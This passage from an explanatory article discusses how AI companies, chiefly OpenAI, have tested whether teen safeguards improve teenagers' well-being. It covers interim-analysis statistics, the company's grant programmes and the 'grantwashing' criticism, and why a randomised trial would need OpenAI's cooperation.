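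The team also has to decide when to look at the data. If it checks ten times during a trial and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Statisticians have stricter thresholds for early looks, and the independent board can use these thresholds to stop a trial for safety.

### What companies have done so far

No AI company seems to have published a randomised trial of whether a teen safeguard improves teenagers' well-being. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it promised to "measure and publish what we are learning", but the safety results it cited came from testing the chatbot's replies. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), it said that outside partners help it evaluate how well its safeguards work, but gave no findings. It also reported promising early gains in student performance from tools like its study mode, so it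 has measured at least one outcome beyond the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes a collaboration that consists mainly of meetings and of guidance for families and clinicians.

OpenAI also offered up to $2 million for outside research in December 2025 and received more than 1,000 applications, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). Two weeks later, an article by developmental psychology and AI researchers called the programme "grantwashing". UC Riverside's *Beware OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* (2025) reports their main objections, which were that individual grants ran from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, and that OpenAI was withholding the data that would help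 researchers most, its records of how people use the product.

A larger programme, announced in September 2026, answers the objection about money. It offers $5 million for research on 13-to-17-year-olds, up to $1 million per project, and its topics include whether safeguards work. OpenAI was due to choose the projects by November 13 and wants early findings in the first quarter of 2027. It strongly encourages researchers to publish but doesn't require them to, so they could still report an unwelcome result only to the company.

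The announcement doesn't offer researchers usage data or a way to assign teenagers to different versions of ChatGPT. Paying 8,800 teenagers $25 each to answer questionnaires would cost $220,000, which one of the larger grants would easily cover. But the researchers couldn't run the staggered trial unless OpenAI agreed to assign the teenagers at random.
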